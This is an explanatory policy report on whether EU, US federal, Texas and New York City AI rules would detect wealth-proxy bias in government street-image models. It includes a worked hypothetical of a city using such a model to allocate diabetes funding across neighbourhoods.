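The EU's AI Act of 2024 is in force, according to the EU legal database EUR-Lex, but its rules for "high-risk" systems have not started. These rules cover areas including risk management, data quality and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. They were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, states that late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision made compliance harder than expected. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

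Annex III of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Its policing entries also mostly concern individuals, such as the risk that someone will reoffend. A map that ranks neighbourhoods for a new clinic doesn't assess any individual, so it would probably fall outside the list. It might be covered if it determined who could apply for a benefit. Togo's emergency scheme gave nothing to people outside the listed cantons, and a European version would come much closer to judging eligibility.

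The developer of a high-risk system must check its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and test the system against measures chosen in advance. A public body that uses the system must write a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, which groups this could affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. An official could complete the assessment without running the model on any images. The postponement also covers this duty, because the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets separate dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 27.

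People affected by a high-risk system will also be able to ask for an explanation of its role in a decision about them. Giving that explanation does not require an explanation audit, because a city could truthfully say that a score counted towards its decision without knowing what the score was based on.

One of the amendments makes behavioural audits easier. It lets public bodies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary, even in systems that aren't high-risk. The regulation's example is risk scores for people applying for public permits and licences. A city that only wants to compare a model's errors in rich and poor districts doesn't need this permission, because it can use average incomes, which are not data about any one person.

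### Federal agencies in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets rules for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact, even with human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, civil rights, health or access to critical government resources. The memo presumes that a crime forecast used as a principal basis for a law enforcement decision is high-impact, with no exception for forecasts about places.

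The memo could also cover health maps. The CDC has used modelled county obesity rates to decide which places could apply for one of its programmes. If the CDC used an image model for this, the memo would probably apply, because it covers access by organisations as well as individuals.

Under the memo, an agency must test a high-impact system before launch in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". If the vendor keeps the code and data secret, the agency must find another way to test, such as querying the system and observing its outputs. An agency could run this kind of behavioural audit with edited street photographs, although the memo doesn't specify which inputs to try. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data and any risk of unlawful discrimination, and compares the expected benefit with its existing process. If that process already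 uses census data, the comparison is close to one with a non-image baseline. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment.

Agencies must publish only summaries of any waivers and of any decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't, so they don't have to publish the tests or the assessments. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

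Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied and found that some had, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying can be legitimate, since a score may inform a decision without being a principal basis for it, but it also ends the duty to test. The memo doesn't bind cities, which are the main buyers of street-image systems.

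### Texas and its cities

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* took effect in September 2025 and binds cities. Its strictest duties apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, decisions that significantly affect a person's access to a government service. An output counts as a controlling factor if it could change the outcome, so a model that influences which district gets a clinic might qualify. Dallas's trash-truck cameras are less likely to qualify, because a citation is a penalty rather than a service.

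The Texas law also exempts any system intended to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment". A vendor could describe almost any ranking of places that way, since officials make the decision afterwards. The EU's Act has a nearly identical exemption, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that developers still have to register exempt systems in an EU database, with simplified information. Texas cities have to inventory only the systems that count as heightened scrutiny.

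The detailed rules come from the Texas Department of Information Resources and took effect on March 18, 2026 (Texas Secretary of State, 2026). Before buying or using a heightened scrutiny system, a city must write a risk assessment covering security, accuracy, operational efficiency, the training data and how the system makes decisions. A city employee named as AI Risk Officer then approves or refuses the system.

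An earlier draft required measurements of "model latency, uptime, and error rate". The software company Workday objected that agencies may not have such details for products they buy, and the department removed the list. The removal probably matters less than it seems to, because "error rate", listed beside uptime, most likely referred to software failures rather than wrong predictions. The bigger gap is that the accuracy requirement does not call for separate figures for each district, so a single citywide figure would seem to satisfy it.

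An ethics code in the same rules applies to every AI system a city uses, including one that only ranks places. It requires cities to monitor accuracy before and after launch and to make sure the data behind a system adequately represent the people it makes predictions about. It also forbids "unlawful harm", but the law defines this as illegal harm to members of a protected class, and poor people aren't normally a protected class. A wealth proxy would matter under that definition mainly where it also disadvantaged a protected group such as Black residents.

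State agencies' impact assessments are confidential by law. Neither the law nor the rules require cities to publish theirs.

### New York's list

Under New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022, agencies must report each year on any machine-learning or predictive tool that helps them make decisions affecting the public. This would include a model that scores places. The latest report lists 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025, up from 31 at 11 in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Residents and researchers can use the public list to see which systems to ask about. But the law requires no test, and an agency can report a tool after it has started using it.

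### What published assessments have tested

A web search in December 2026 found no published assessment that tested a government's street-image or satellite system for wealth proxies or compared its errors across districts. The search didn't cover cities' AI registers or procurement files, which might contain one. Texas cities have had to write risk assessments only since March, and in May GovTech described agencies as just beginning to work under the new framework.

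The City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) comes closest to an assessment. The city's auditors surveyed 27 departments, interviewed staff and watched some of them use AI. One department used it to assess pavement conditions, storm drains and street markings and to choose which to repair first, so the audit included a system that ranks places. The auditors found no breaches of city policy and concluded that staff checked AI output for accuracy. They describe no test of whether the road software was equally accurate in different neighbourhoods. Their objectives, to find out how the city used AI and whether it had written procedures, didn't require one.

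The City of Detroit (2025) describes only how staff use its street imagery. Assessors use it to check buildings from their desks, and blight inspectors use it to target commercial areas. In Seattle, a city law requires an annual review of certain surveillance technologies. The Seattle City Auditor found that the transport department had been slow to document why it put new traffic cameras where it did. Seattle's cameras don't score neighbourhoods, but it would also be useful to ask why street-image surveys are done where they are.

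Some cities run trials before they buy. Stockton, California, tried City Detect's system for five days before signing a contract for $237,600 a year, according to Urgent Communications' *AI-powered cameras to sweep streets for code violations in a California city*. A trial like this can show whether the software's flags are useful to officers, but not which violations it misses.

### Whether human review is enough

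Officials and vendors usually answer concerns about these systems by saying that a person makes the decision. PublicCEO's *In Stockton, Code Enforcement Got Smarter by Putting People First* (2026) describes the city's system as an outreach programme in which an officer reviews every flagged property before anyone contacts the owner. Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025) reports that John Hamilton, city administrator of Huntsville, Alabama, promised "no enforcement bots", and that if the software finds a possible problem, a human inspector takes a closer look, "just like they would today".

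This is a reasonable defence for visible offences. An officer can tell from a photograph whether the software has mistaken a hedge for a heap of rubbish, and a letter sent in error does much less damage than a fine. Hamilton is also right to compare the system with existing inspections, which have their own errors.

The limited evidence on such review is discouraging. In 2024, AI cameras on New York buses led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets for blocking bus lanes, more than 870 of them to legally parked vehicles, according to the Rutgers Center for Urban Policy Research's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions, official says*. A transit agency in California also ticketed legally parked cars. Both agencies said staff were reviewing the cases. Without the total number of tickets, these figures don't give an error rate, and findings about parking may not apply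 to housing. But the figures show that thousands of errors can get past a review process, even on a question as concrete as where a car was parked.

Reviewers also never see what the software fails to flag, and the federal memo's list of AI risks includes systems that fail to act without alerting anyone. Reviewers may not correct a wealth proxy either. A reviewer who sees a shabby street and a high estimate of illness may well find the estimate convincing because the street looks poor, which is also why the model's estimate was high.

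The quality of the review matters too, but the Texas rules don't define it. An employee of the Department of Information Resources asked the department to define "real human review" or "careful thought" in the rules. The department declined, saying that it "cannot regulate human error" and that each public body is responsible for appointing competent staff. It could at least have required cities to record how often reviewers overrule the software.

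### A city buys a model to place health funding

Suppose a city has 200 neighbourhoods and money for diabetes programmes in 40 of them. It buys a street-image model trained on the CDC's PLACES estimates and funds the 40 neighbourhoods with the highest predicted rates. The model relies heavily on the condition of housing. The table compares these neighbourhoods with the 40 where complete medical records would show the most diabetes.

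| | Shabby-looking | Well-kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Truly among the 40 with most diabetes | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Chosen by the model | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Chosen correctly | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Missed | 6 (21%) | 11 (92%) | 17 |

The model does much better than random selection, which would get about 8 of the 40 right. It classifies 166 of the 200 neighbourhoods correctly, so the vendor can advertise 83% accuracy, but a list with no neighbourhoods on it would score 80%. The main problem is that the model misses nearly all the well-kept neighbourhoods with high diabetes rates, perhaps places where older people have looked after their houses for decades.

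A check for racial discrimination could miss this problem. If 20 of the 40 high-diabetes neighbourhoods are mostly White, and the model misses 9 of those and 8 of the other 20, the two error rates are almost equal. In many American cities, race and housing condition are more closely linked than in this example, so a racial comparison would reveal part of the error.

The next table applies the kinds of check found in the four sets of rules. Not all of these checks would bind this city. In Texas, for instance, the city might avoid the risk assessment by calling the ranking preparatory, though the ethics code would still apply.

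| Check | What it could catch | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (Texas) | A model that is useless everywhere | The 92% miss rate in well-kept neighbourhoods |
| Description of the training data (EU, federal, Texas) | Labels calculated from age, race and education | A wealth cue in the photographs |
| Test against real-world outcomes (federal) | Errors in the PLACES labels, or failure to transfer to this city | The uneven miss rates, unless the city breaks down the results by housing or income |
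| Comparison with the existing process (federal) | Images that add nothing to census data | A wealth cue in a model that still beats the old process |
| Check for unlawful discrimination (EU, federal) | Errors that fall on one racial group | Errors that follow wealth but not race |
| Monitoring after launch (EU, federal, Texas) | Estimates that fall after houses get new paint, if the city has fresh medical records | The same fall, if the city has only the model's own estimates |
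| Public list of tools (New York) | Nothing directly | Every error above |

The test against real-world outcomes is the most valuable of these checks, but only if the city uses medical records like Minnesota's, at least for a sample of neighbourhoods, rather than the PLACES estimates the model learned from.

Human review helps less with diabetes than with rubbish and broken windows, because reviewers can't see diabetes in a photograph. Even if they had medical records for the 40 chosen neighbourhoods and removed all 17 wrong choices, the 17 neighbourhoods that the model missed would still have no funding. Filling the 17 empty places from further down the model's ranking would mostly add more neighbourhoods that look shabby.

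Reviewers could do more good by checking the records for a random 40 of the 160 neighbourhoods that the model *didn't* choose. They should expect to find about four with high diabetes rates, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. Most of these would probably be well kept, which would strongly suggest that the model was relying on how well kept a neighbourhood looks.

To show that the model uses housing condition, the city would still have to edit the photographs and run both versions through the vendor's software. None of the four sets of rules specifically requires this test. A city could run it by querying the closed system, as in the federal approach, but would have to negotiate that access into its contract, preferably before paying.
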